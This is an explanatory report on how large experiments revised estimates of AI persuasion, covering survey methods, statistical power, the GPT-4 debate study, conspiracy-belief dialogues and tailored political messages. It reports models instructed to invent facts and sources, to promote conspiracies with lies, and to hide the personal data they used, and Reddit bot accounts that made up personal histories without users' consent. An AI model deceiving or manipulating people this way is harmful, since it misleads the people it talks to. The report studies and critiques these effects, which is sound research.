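# How large follow-up experiments revised estimates of AI persuasion

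## How experiments measure persuasion by AI

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people think or do. The system is nearly always a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text and can write an argument or hold a conversation. Campaigns, advertisers, and governments that worry about foreign manipulation of their voters all have an interest in it. Small studies between 2023 and 2025 suggested that AI can change people's views a lot. The most famous was a debate experiment with GPT-4, a model from OpenAI. Later experiments with thousands and tens of thousands of participants lowered the estimates for some claims and raised them for others. Some of the change probably came from testing newer models and longer conversations, but small samples can also inflate an estimate even if the models and the people stay the same.

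### The steps of an experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three survey experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Their procedure is a good example of how such experiments work. Participants came from Prolific, a platform that pays people to answer surveys. Each participant passed a short writing test and received one political issue at random. They rated their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, then explained their view in a text box. Some were then randomly assigned to a text conversation with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. These conversations ran for two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. Others were assigned to read a fixed 200-word message written by a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Immediately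 afterwards, everyone rated the same three statements again.

The persuasive effect is the average final opinion of people who met a persuader minus that of the control group. Across all the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues tried, it was 9.4 percentage points (pp), meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale.

Experiments need a control group even when researchers know what each person thought beforehand, because people's answers drift without any persuasion. Someone who has just had to write out their reasons may soften a little, or click in a slightly different place the second time. Suppose the treated group goes from 50 to 62 and the control group from 50 to 53. The persuasive effect is then 9 points, and the other 3 come from taking the survey. Random assignment makes this subtraction fair because, with enough people, the two groups start out alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything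 else that nobody thought to measure.

Some researchers also give the control group a placebo. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for a pro-immigration policy while the control group watched a video on an unrelated subject, so that both groups spent time on a task between giving consent and answering the final question.

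Two problems remain. The first is that participants who have just spent nine minutes with a chatbot pushing one stance can guess what the researchers are looking for and may answer accordingly, while the control group has no comparable cue. The second is that some participants drop out. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7% and 3.5% did so after random assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. If a chatbot drives away the people it irritates, results from those who stay will overstate how persuasive it is. The team therefore reran the analysis as if every dropout had kept their initial opinion, and the main results held.

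### Points on a scale, shares of people, votes

An average does not show how the change is spread across participants. Researchers would record a persuasive effect of 10 pp if every participant moved 10 points, or if a fifth of them moved 50 points and the rest did not move.

An average shift of 10 points does not mean that 10% of votes change. If everyone moves up by 10 points, only people who started just below the midpoint change sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy. If a fifth of people move up by 50 points, up to a fifth may change sides, depending on where they started. Even people who come to agree with a policy may not vote for the party that proposes it.

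Chen and colleagues report the results of one experiment as both movement along a scale and change in the share of people in favour, two measures that are easy to confuse. Their chatbot moved an index of three immigration questions by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Because a five-point scale has four steps, that is about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. On one of the three questions, whether "illegal immigrants" should qualify for the lower college fees that state residents pay, the share of people in favour rose by about 13 percentage points. No general formula converts movement along the scale into a change in the share of people in favour.

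The measured effect also depends on which participants are counted. Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of 9.4 percentage points across all participants, but 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the stance and so had more room to move toward it. A headline could accurately use either figure.

Relative figures can make the same gap sound far bigger than percentage points do. In the same experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, was more persuasive than a fixed message from that model by 2.94 pp, or 41% in relative terms. Odds ratios cause similar confusion. The odds of agreement are the share who agree divided by the share who do not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, so 1 means no difference. If 50% agree in one group and 60% in the other, the odds are 1 and 1.5, so an author can truthfully report "50% higher odds" for a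 difference of ten people in a hundred.

### Seeming persuasive and persuading

A simpler method skips most of these steps. Researchers show people texts, ask how persuasive each one seems, and rank the texts, or the models that wrote them, by the ratings. OpenAI classified its o1 model as a "medium risk" for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticise the company for relying on this method, saying it based the classification mainly on raters' perceptions, without experimental evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

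People are bad at judging how persuasive a message is, including people who do it for a living. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes how researchers measured the effects of political messages on 23,167 participants, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict those effects. Both groups did little better than chance, although 91% of the practitioners worked directly on messaging. Predicting a message's effect on others differs slightly from rating a text oneself, but it is close to what a safety evaluator wants from raters.

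Readers' ratings of how persuasive a text is can correlate with their attitudes without showing which text persuades more. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude across 40 cases. But such correlations are calculated across people, while an evaluator wants to compare texts. Suppose two readers rate text A 8 and 6 out of 10 and move by 9 and 5 points, while two others rate text B 7 and 5 and move by 10 and 6. Within each text, the reader who gives the higher rating moves further, and the correlation across all four readers is about 0.76. Yet text A has the higher average rating (7 against 6) and text B moves readers more on average (8 points against 7), so an evaluator who trusted the ratings would pick the less persuasive text.

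Readers' ratings of messages can provide information about the readers but still fail to rank the messages by how well they persuade. One plausible reason is that readers give high ratings to arguments for things they already believe, where there is the least room to change their minds.

### How many people it takes

Measuring actual change takes many participants because opinions differ so much to begin with. If, for example, answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, a measure of how widely they spread around their average, and each group has n people, then the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of 25 × √(2/n) points. The standard error is the typical amount by which that difference would vary by chance from one run of the experiment to the next.

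By the usual 5% test, researchers call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They also want a good chance of detecting an effect that is really there, conventionally 80%, which statisticians call the power of the study. For that the true effect has to sit another 0.84 standard errors above the bar, so 2.8 in all. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

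n per group ≈ 15.7 × 25² / effect² = 15.7 × 625 / effect²

Detecting an effect of 5 pp takes roughly 390 people per group. Detecting an effect of 1 pp takes about 9,800, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect one-fifth as large needs twenty-five times as many people. It is therefore fairly easy to test whether a chatbot persuades at all, but many current disputes concern effects smaller than 1 pp. Testing whether one version of a chatbot is 0.5 pp more persuasive than another takes some 39,000 people per group.

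Asking participants for their opinions before trying to persuade them reduces the number of participants an experiment needs. Most of the variation in final answers exists before the persuasion attempt, and analysts can use the first answers to remove much of it. If first and final answers correlate at r, the remaining variance is 1 − r² of the original, and the required sample shrinks in proportion. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this approach in six studies in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* and concluded that it made estimates much more precise, usually without changing the results.

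The second half of that conclusion has weakened. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, reran the comparison on 13,163 American adults with six well-known political science experiments. Asking participants for their views before the treatment as well as after cut the standard error by a median of 49%. It also shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average (the 95% confidence interval, the range reasonably compatible with the data, was roughly 12% to 29%). People may be trying to stay consistent with their first answer. The shrinkage was concentrated among participants who could correctly say whether their answer had changed, but Jordan and colleagues consider this only suggestive because the treatment itself affects who answers that correctly.

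AI persuasion experiments mostly keep treatment and control in separate groups. In the three experiments of that kind the median cut in the standard error was smaller, 41%, and the effects shrank by 21%. Those figures, put into the formula above, give approximate sample sizes per group:

| True effect | Opinion asked only afterwards | Asked before and after | Asked before and after, if the measured effect shrinks by 21% |
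|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pp | 100 | 35 | 55 |
| 5 pp | 390 | 140 | 220 |
| 1 pp | 9,800 | 3,400 | 5,500 |

Even with the shrinkage, asking the first question reduces the number of participants needed by over 40%, and Jordan and colleagues still recommend it for most purposes. It is far from certain that the same shrinkage applies to long conversations with a chatbot. If it does, experiments like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues somewhat understate the chatbot's effect.

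A more radical way to reduce the sample size is the within-subject design, in which every participant gets both the treatment and the control condition, in random order. This design suits persuasion poorly because a person convinced by the chatbot in the first round does not become unconvinced for the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the combined estimate equals the true effect plus half the difference between two carryover effects, that of the control condition minus that of the treatment. If the treatment effect fully persists into the second round and the control condition has no carryover, the estimate is half the true effect.

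### Why small studies overshoot

Experiments with low statistical power often miss real effects, and when they do detect one, they tend to overestimate its size.

Suppose a chatbot's true effect is 3 pp, and a team tests it on 100 people per group, asking for opinions only afterwards. The standard error is 3.5 pp, so an estimate must reach 6.9 pp, more than twice the true effect, to count as significant. The team has about a 13% chance of a significant result in the right direction, and such results average 8.7 pp, nearly three times the true effect. With 5,000 people per group, the threshold falls to about 1 pp, practically every run gives a significant result, and the significant estimates average 3 pp.

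Journals' and journalists' preference for significant findings is enough to inflate published estimates, even if no one cheats. Jordan and colleagues say this preference, together with noisy data, can make published experiments misrepresent the evidence. The cleanest remedy is to look at every experiment, published or not. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) could do this for American campaign advertising because it drew on a complete archive of 146 experiments, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents.

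When a small study drew attention because its result was striking, a larger study should therefore find a smaller effect, on average. Such a drop is still weak evidence about any particular study, because the larger experiment may have used another model, other issues or a different comparison, and a noisy early estimate can still be right. Attention to striking results also cannot explain the estimates that rose.

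### What preregistration can do

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis before collecting the data. Without it, a team with five outcomes, several subgroups and a few defensible ways of excluding inattentive participants has dozens of chances at a significant result, and may sincerely come to believe that it had always meant to run the analysis that worked. A public plan removes most of that freedom, or at least lets readers see when a team has used it. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered an analysis of model size that pooled all their models, then added separate analyses for two types of model and marked those as not preregistered, so readers can give them less weight. Jordan and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they replaced a planned analysis with a simpler one after the planned version showed no clear pattern. The change looks harmless, but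 outsiders could not have checked it without a public plan.

Preregistration does not fix a bad measure, though. A team can preregister a study of how persuasive texts seem to raters and still learn little about persuasion. Preregistration also does not make paid survey-takers behave like voters at home or oblige anyone to publish a null result, although a registered plan with no paper is at least a clue that a result went unpublished. Most importantly, it does not increase the number of participants. The team with 100 people per group could have registered every detail in advance and would still have needed an estimate of at least 6.9 pp to report a significant effect, even though the chatbot's true effect was 3 pp.

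## Early findings of strong persuasion and the GPT-4 debate experiment

Early research on AI persuasion mostly compared a fixed text written by a model with one written by a person. Two studies found that arguments and propaganda by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, were about as persuasive as those written by people, according to a summary by the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 researchers tested newer models and began to let participants argue back.

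### Anthropic's comparison of written arguments

In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues published an Anthropic study of whether each generation of models persuades better than the last. They chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims on each, 56 in all. For each claim, three participants wrote arguments of about 250 words, with a bonus offered to the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four instructions, one of which allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again. In total, 3,832 people took part.

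Newer models shifted readers' views more than older models of the same class did. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored slightly below the human writers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Axios headline, *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), barely exaggerated Anthropic's own phrase, "roughly as persuasive as humans". However, a non-significant difference only means that the data are compatible with no gap, and they may also be compatible with a modest one.

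Anthropic included a control condition to measure how far inattention and response bias move people's answers, but it is weaker than it looks. Participants read an argument by Claude 2 against an indisputable fact, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers hardly changed. But someone who moves from 4 to 5 on a question about space ethics to please the researchers will not agree that water freezes at some other temperature. A control group that answered the same opinion questions, like the one Chen and colleagues at Yale used, would have detected such shifts.

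Politeness should inflate all the models' scores about equally, so the flaw matters little for comparisons between them but more for the size of the effect. Most readers moved up by one point or not at all. One point on a seven-point scale is a sixth of its length, or about 17 percentage points, so a few polite answers could account for a good part of the average shift.

Anthropic also averaged each model's score over all four instructions. The one that let models make things up worked best overall, so a propagandist who used only that instruction would probably do better than the published average. But the human writers were not experts in persuasion, which favors the models in the comparison with people.

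### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found a much larger effect from conversation in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds of text conversation with the model, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. The model was given their reasons and rating and instructed to change their mind. The control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

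In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief in the conspiracy theory by 16.8 percentage points relative to the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second by 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The effect was still present two months later. It was smaller, at 5.8 points, but still above zero among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. Many psychologists had explained conspiracy beliefs by needs such as certainty or a sense of control, which gave them little reason to expect facts to help.

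Costello and colleagues kept only participants who started above the midpoint, so these numbers are better compared with the 15.2 pp that Hackenburg and colleagues found among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's stance than with their lower average of 9.4 pp for political issues. Selecting strong believers also creates a risk that their ratings will fall without any persuasion, because some of them will have given an unusually high rating the first time. But the control group was selected the same way, and its belief fell by only about 1% in the first experiment.

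News reports usually gave the result as a 20% reduction in belief. This is a relative figure, so someone who started at 80 would end at 64, still above the midpoint. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory with the model ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, likened conspiracy theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* notes that most participants still believed their theory afterwards.

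The model tailored its replies to each person's own reasons, but the two experiments could not test whether the tailoring caused the effect because they had no untailored conversation for comparison. A follow-up, *Just the facts*, changed features of the conversation across eight versions with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes.

Phelan, writing for the publisher of *Science* in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the original paper's team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. In the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a fall of about 20%. The 16.8 and 12.3 pp above predate the correction, so they may shift a little. Other experiments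 also support the result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two more by a team that includes Rand, with 1,514 people who held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk.

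*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested an optimistic reading of the 2024 paper, that chatbots persuade because they have the facts on their side. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it and whose instructions allowed it to lie. Across several leading models, the truth had no consistent advantage. Belief rose substantially when the model promoted the theory and fell substantially when it debunked it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

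Accuracy had some advantages. Debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief than promotion did, and a later correction could undo the effect of promotion. Telling the model to give only accurate information made promotion far less effective, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. When participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking made the posts much better, while promotion barely affected them. The experiments make it hard to argue that the 2024 effect depended on the model being right, but because all participants began unsure, they do not show that a chatbot can convert someone who firmly rejects a theory.

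### The unpublished Reddit experiment

The strongest claim of the period comes from an unpublished experiment. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not ask the users for consent, and some of the accounts invented personal histories to support their arguments. A draft summary claimed that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers said they would not publish.

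Outsiders cannot check the claim without a paper or data, and the design would be a problem even if they could. The researchers counted "deltas", which forum users award to comments that changed their view. A delta is a public courtesy on a forum where people are expected to be open-minded, and it does not measure how far an opinion moved or whether the change lasted. The human benchmark also seems to have been ordinary forum comments, whose authors were not randomly assigned and many of whom may have made little effort. Such a comparison can easily produce a large ratio, but that ratio cannot be converted into a persuasive effect. The experiment is a good reason to worry about research ethics and undisclosed bots, but its figures should not change estimates of how persuasive AI is.

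### The debate experiment

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate either each other or GPT-4. They had posted an earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, in March 2024, with 820 participants and nearly the same results. Earlier studies had mixed results on whether AI personalization, where a model tailors messages to data about the reader, makes the messages more persuasive. Salvi and colleagues seemed to have found a large benefit in live conversation.

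The researchers randomly varied three things. The opponent was either a human or GPT-4. The opponent either received six facts about the participant (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation) or received none. The topic was one on which people's opinions tend to be weak, moderate or strong. This made 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions with 50 debates each, or 600 debates in total. Half of the debates had two human participants and the other half had one, for a total of 900 people.

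Before each debate, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. They then learned which side they had to argue, which the researchers had assigned at random, regardless of their opinion. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent, and three for a conclusion, and then rated the proposition again. GPT-4 followed the same stages but was instructed to write only one or two sentences in each. When it had personal data, it was also instructed to "astutely use this information" to choose more convincing arguments.

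Salvi and colleagues scored every answer by how much it agreed with the opponent's side. If a participant assigned to argue for school uniforms lowered their agreement from 4 to 3, they had moved one point toward their opponent, who argued against uniforms. Reversing the scale for everyone on the "for" side let the researchers analyse both sides together.

On this measure, most debates moved people away from their opponent's position. In the first version of the paper, people who debated another human without personal data moved away by an average of 0.22 points (about 5.5 pp). People who debated GPT-4 with personal data moved toward its position by an average of 0.14 points (about 3.5 pp), and this was the only condition with average movement toward the opponent. The gap between the two conditions is 0.36 points, or 9 pp. A simple linear regression in the published version gives the same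 gap, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.60 points (3 to 15 pp).

More than half of the 9 pp gap comes from people hardening their views after they debated a human. The researchers suspect that participants persuaded themselves, since they had to write arguments for their own side before reading any for the other. If so, GPT-4 may have persuaded people more than the 3.5 pp suggests, because it first had to overcome that self-persuasion. The experiment couldn't measure how much more, because it had no group that wrote arguments without facing an opponent. The 9 pp is therefore only the difference between GPT-4 and human opponents, and its similarity to the 9.4 pp from Hackenburg and colleagues is a coincidence.

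The human opponents also did not set a high standard for comparison. They were paid survey-takers with a few minutes to defend a randomly assigned side, and none were trained debaters or campaigners. To check whether the random assignment explained the result, Salvi and colleagues kept only the opponents who happened to agree with their assigned side. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive, but with so few people left the interval was very wide, from 6% to 367% higher odds.

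### From 81.2% higher odds to 64.4%

In the paper's headline result, GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of producing greater agreement after the debate than a human without such data (interval 26.0% to 160.7%), an odds ratio of 1.812. Salvi and colleagues used odds because the answers 1 to 5 have an order but may not be evenly spaced. "Strongly disagree" could be further from "disagree" than "disagree" is from "neutral". Their model compares people who started with the same opinion and assumes that the odds ratio for ending above a given answer is the same across the scale.

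The authors also express this as a percentage: GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, leaving out cases where the two were equally persuasive. To see where that comes from, take one person who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human, and check whether each ends up agreeing with their opponent. Call the first person's chance of doing so p and the second's q. If both agree or neither does, the pair is a tie. GPT-4 comes out ahead with probability p(1 − q) and the human with probability q(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives

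p(1 − q) / q(1 − p) = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

and the right-hand side is the odds ratio. For every untied pair that favours the human, then, 1.812 favour GPT-4, and GPT-4's share of the untied pairs is

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

Applying the same formula to the ends of the interval, 1.260 and 2.607, gives 56% and 72%. An even contest would be 50%, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage to a large one.

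GPT-4's share of wins is much lower when ties are counted. If half the people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, an odds ratio of 1.812 means that 64.4% of those who debate GPT-4 do. GPT-4 then comes out ahead in 32% of all pairs and the human in 18%, and the other 50% are ties. With all five possible answers, there are fewer ties and the formula is only approximate. If the people who debated a human were spread evenly over the five answers, GPT-4 would be ahead in 49% of pairs and the human in 31%, with 20% tied. GPT-4 would then win 62% of the untied pairs, slightly below the published figure.

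The table gives the odds ratios for all three conditions relative to human debates without personal data. The last column applies the formula above.

| Opponent | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | 1.81 | 1.26 to 2.61 | 64% (56% to 72%) |
| GPT-4 without personal data | 1.22 | 0.84 to 1.77 | 55% (46% to 64%) |
| Human with personal data | 0.84 | 0.58 to 1.23 | 46% (37% to 55%) |

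Without personal data, GPT-4 did slightly better than humans, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.30). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 30% of such experiments. Humans with personal data did slightly worse than humans without it, but this difference was not significant either. They had to use some of their writing time to read the information, which may have hurt their performance.

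### How the press restated the result

EPFL, where most of the team worked, reported the first version carefully. Its article *AI's new power of persuasion* kept the word "odds" and made clear that the comparison was with human debaters. Other accounts left out details. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* mentioned the personal data but gave the result as "more persuasive than humans 64% of the time", without mentioning ties.

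Ticong (2025), in *'Fascinating and Terrifying'*, an article on the technology site eWeek, went further. Its full headline includes "AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans", although the debates had no winners and no participant faced both kinds of opponent. The article reports as separate findings that GPT-4 outperformed humans in 64% of debates and that tailoring made it 81% more likely to shift opinions, but these are the same result in different units. A reader would naturally assume that 64% describes GPT-4 without tailoring, but the figure without tailoring is about 55%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even contest.

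"81% more likely" is also the wrong way to describe 81% higher odds. If 50% of people agreed with a human opponent, an 81% increase in likelihood would bring agreement to over 90%, but 81% higher odds would bring it to 64.4%, a relative increase of 29%. The increases in odds and likelihood are close only when the outcome is rare. If 5% of people agreed with a human opponent, 81% higher odds would raise that to 8.7%, a relative increase of 74%.

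Two months later Dolan (2025) covered the paper for PsyPost, a psychology news site, under a headline with a quotation calling AI's superhuman persuasiveness "already a reality". Salvi and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say it is not a realistic measure of persuasion outside the laboratory. But they also raise alarm themselves, urging online platforms in their discussion to "seriously consider" the threat of AI persuasion.

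### Whether the personal data made the difference

GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than humans with personal data but not without it. This difference in significance does not show that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, as many readers concluded, because two results on opposite sides of the significance threshold can be almost identical. Suppose GPT-4 had a true odds ratio of 1.5 against humans both with and without the data. In an experiment of this size, each version would have only a slightly better than even chance of producing a significant result, so one could easily pass and the other fail even if the data had no effect.

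Finding out whether personal data helped GPT-4 requires comparing the versions with and without it directly, because the overlap between their intervals does not show that the data made no difference. Both odds ratios use the same reference group, the people who debated a human who had no personal data about them. If that group happened to be unusually stubborn, both versions of GPT-4 would look more persuasive than they are. Comparing the two versions with each other removes this shared error.

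Salvi and colleagues directly compared GPT-4 with and without personal data and found that it was significantly more persuasive with the data (P = 0.04). Critics are therefore mistaken when they say the team merely compared a significant result with a non-significant one. Still, this evidence is much weaker than the headline result, which had a P value below 0.01 and concerns a different question. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data (1.81) by the one without it (1.22) gives an odds ratio of about 1.49 for the data itself, which means GPT-4 with personal data would come out ahead in about 60% of untied pairs. The P value implies a confidence interval from barely above 1 to about 2.2. The 2024 version of the paper reports the same P value, but it uses mostly the same data, so it is not a second confirmation.

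An estimate this close to the threshold for statistical significance may also be inflated, as significant results from small studies tend to be. With about 150 people in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, the odds ratio had to reach roughly 1.46 to be significant. The result of 1.49 could therefore reflect a large true effect or a much smaller one that chance exaggerated.

The transcripts don't help much in deciding between the two. Salvi and colleagues measured features such as emotional tone, analytical language and readability, and found no meaningful difference between the texts GPT-4 wrote with personal data and those it wrote without. They suggest that the model chose different arguments for different people, which these measures could miss. That is plausible, but they formed this hypothesis after seeing the results.

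Participants' beliefs about their opponent do not obviously explain the result either. They recognised GPT-4 as an AI in about three of four debates, and people who thought they were facing an AI moved further toward its position. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to a machine, or perhaps they took good arguments as a sign that their opponent was one. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data over humans shrank only from 81% to 70% higher odds.

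GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed humans on topics where opinions tend to be weak or moderate, but not where they tend to be strong. On the strong-opinion topics, the odds were 64% higher, with an interval from 15% lower to 216% higher. The lack of significance does not show that strong opinions protect people, because 64% is not far from the overall 81% and the interval includes both no effect and a tripling of the odds. The team also ran its originally preregistered analysis, which did not include humans with personal data as a full condition, and found a significant effect for all three groups of topics.

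The number of participants was a larger limitation than this change of plan, and according to the paper, it was not chosen with a statistical calculation. In the paper's first version, changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, or 30 pp. With 150 people per group, the formula from the previous section gives a standard error of about 3.5 pp for the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal data. A benefit from personal data would have to be almost 10 pp for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about as large as the whole effect of a conversation with a chatbot in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Later experiments with far more participants could detect much smaller benefits, and most of the benefits they found were that small.

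## Experiments on tailoring messages to the person

The debate experiment is the best-known evidence for the older idea that a persuader who knows someone's age, politics or personality will persuade that person more. Political campaigns use such information to tailor their messages, a practice called microtargeting. It gained a sinister reputation after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data from 50 million Facebook users to target ads in the 2016 American election. Language models could make microtargeting far cheaper, because they can write a separate message for every voter.

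### When tailoring can help

Tailoring only helps if different people respond best to different messages, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether they do. Suppose message A moves young people 8 points and old people 4, while message B moves young people 6 and old people 3. The groups respond differently, but A is the better choice for both, so knowing someone's age doesn't help a campaign choose a message.

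Now suppose B moves young people 4 points and old people 8. If the campaign sends each group its better message, the average effect is 8 points, compared with 6 for sending either message to everyone. The gain from tailoring is 2 points. If the campaign also has a message C that moves everybody 7 points, the gain falls to 1. In general:

gain from tailoring = average effect of each person's best message − average effect of the best single message

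This difference can't be negative for a persuader who knows which message works on whom. But a language model has to predict that from a profile, and a campaign that sent each group the wrong message would get only 4 points. In the last version of the example, matched messages beat mismatched ones by 4 points but beat the best generic message by only 1. An experiment that compares only matched and mismatched messages can therefore make tailoring look much more useful than it is.

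### Ratings of tailored messages

Most of the early support for tailoring came from studies that compared matched and mismatched messages, usually by asking people to rate them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for opposite ends of four personality traits, such as extraversion and introversion. The 120 participants rated which ad in each pair was more effective, then took a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad for extraverts, and the ads for openness and conscientiousness also appealed more to people with those traits, but the ads for agreeableness did not.

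Across the seven studies, 20 of the 33 matching effects were statistically significant, far more than the one or two that chance would produce. But the studies measured how persuasive people found the messages and, in some cases, how much they said they would pay or donate. In a preregistered study, 320 people each saw only one ad and one political speech. They rated matched texts as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay or donate.

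Only the last study compared tailored ads with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people based on each person's most extreme personality trait. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than those who first saw a generic one, on a scale that went up to $2,000, though they did not have to book the trip. This difference was only just significant (P = 0.037), and the equivalent difference for sneakers was not significant.

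Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, measured only perceived persuasiveness. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political ads to appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, and about 800 British participants rated each model's ads from 1 to 5. Each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader lowered the rating by 0.03 points for ChatGPT's ads and 0.01 for GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed significance. The original ads had larger matching effects, 0.07 in a test on 440 people and 0.08 in a second test on 804.

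The paper's simulation makes these effects sound more consequential by estimating that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of 100,000. But it counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of the scale, which they can do without changing any political opinion. Simchon and colleagues defend their measure by citing the 0.41 correlation between ratings and attitudes, but that correlation cannot show which text persuades more. Ratings of the persuader can also mislead. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a charity chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

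### Tailored, untailored and wrongly tailored messages

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured opinions instead, and included the generic message that most earlier studies lacked. Its 8,587 American participants first reported ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A web application inserted some of each participant's answers into a prompt, and GPT-4 immediately wrote that participant a message of about 200 words. The researchers instructed the model to use the facts to choose its arguments, tone and style, but not to reveal that it had them.

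About 64% of participants were assigned a message based on one, three, five, seven or nine of their own attributes. Another 16% got a message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data, 10% got one tailored to attributes they did not have, and a control group of 10% got no message. Each person then answered five questions about one of four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy.

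The table shows the average effects across the issues. The intervals are approximate and follow from the published P values.

| Message | Persuasive effect | Difference from untailored message (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Untailored | 6.20 pp | |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.83 pp | −1.4 pp (−3.6 to 0.8) |
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.12 pp | −3.1 pp (−5.6 to −0.6) |

Correctly tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than untailored ones, though the difference may be due to chance, and the interval includes a gain of at most about 0.8 percentage points (pp). Tailored messages were significantly less persuasive on China (7.29 against 11.94 pp) and NATO (5.62 against 8.37 pp). They were somewhat more persuasive on digital privacy (8.02 against 6.37 pp), but not significantly so. No message had much effect on support for renewable energy, probably because most people already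 supported it.

More data about the person did not clearly help either. Each extra attribute added 0.13 percentage points on average, which was not significantly different from zero, and no attribute was significantly more useful than the others. Tailored messages had a larger effect on people aged 46 or older than on younger people, but this was the only significant result among six subgroup comparisons.

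Messages based on correct attributes beat those based on false ones by 1.7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −0.6 to 4.1. Without the untailored message for comparison, this difference might have looked like a hint that microtargeting works. However, the untailored message was also written from a simpler prompt, which didn't include the instruction to use personal facts and then hide them. That instruction could explain some of the tailored messages' shortfall relative to the untailored one.

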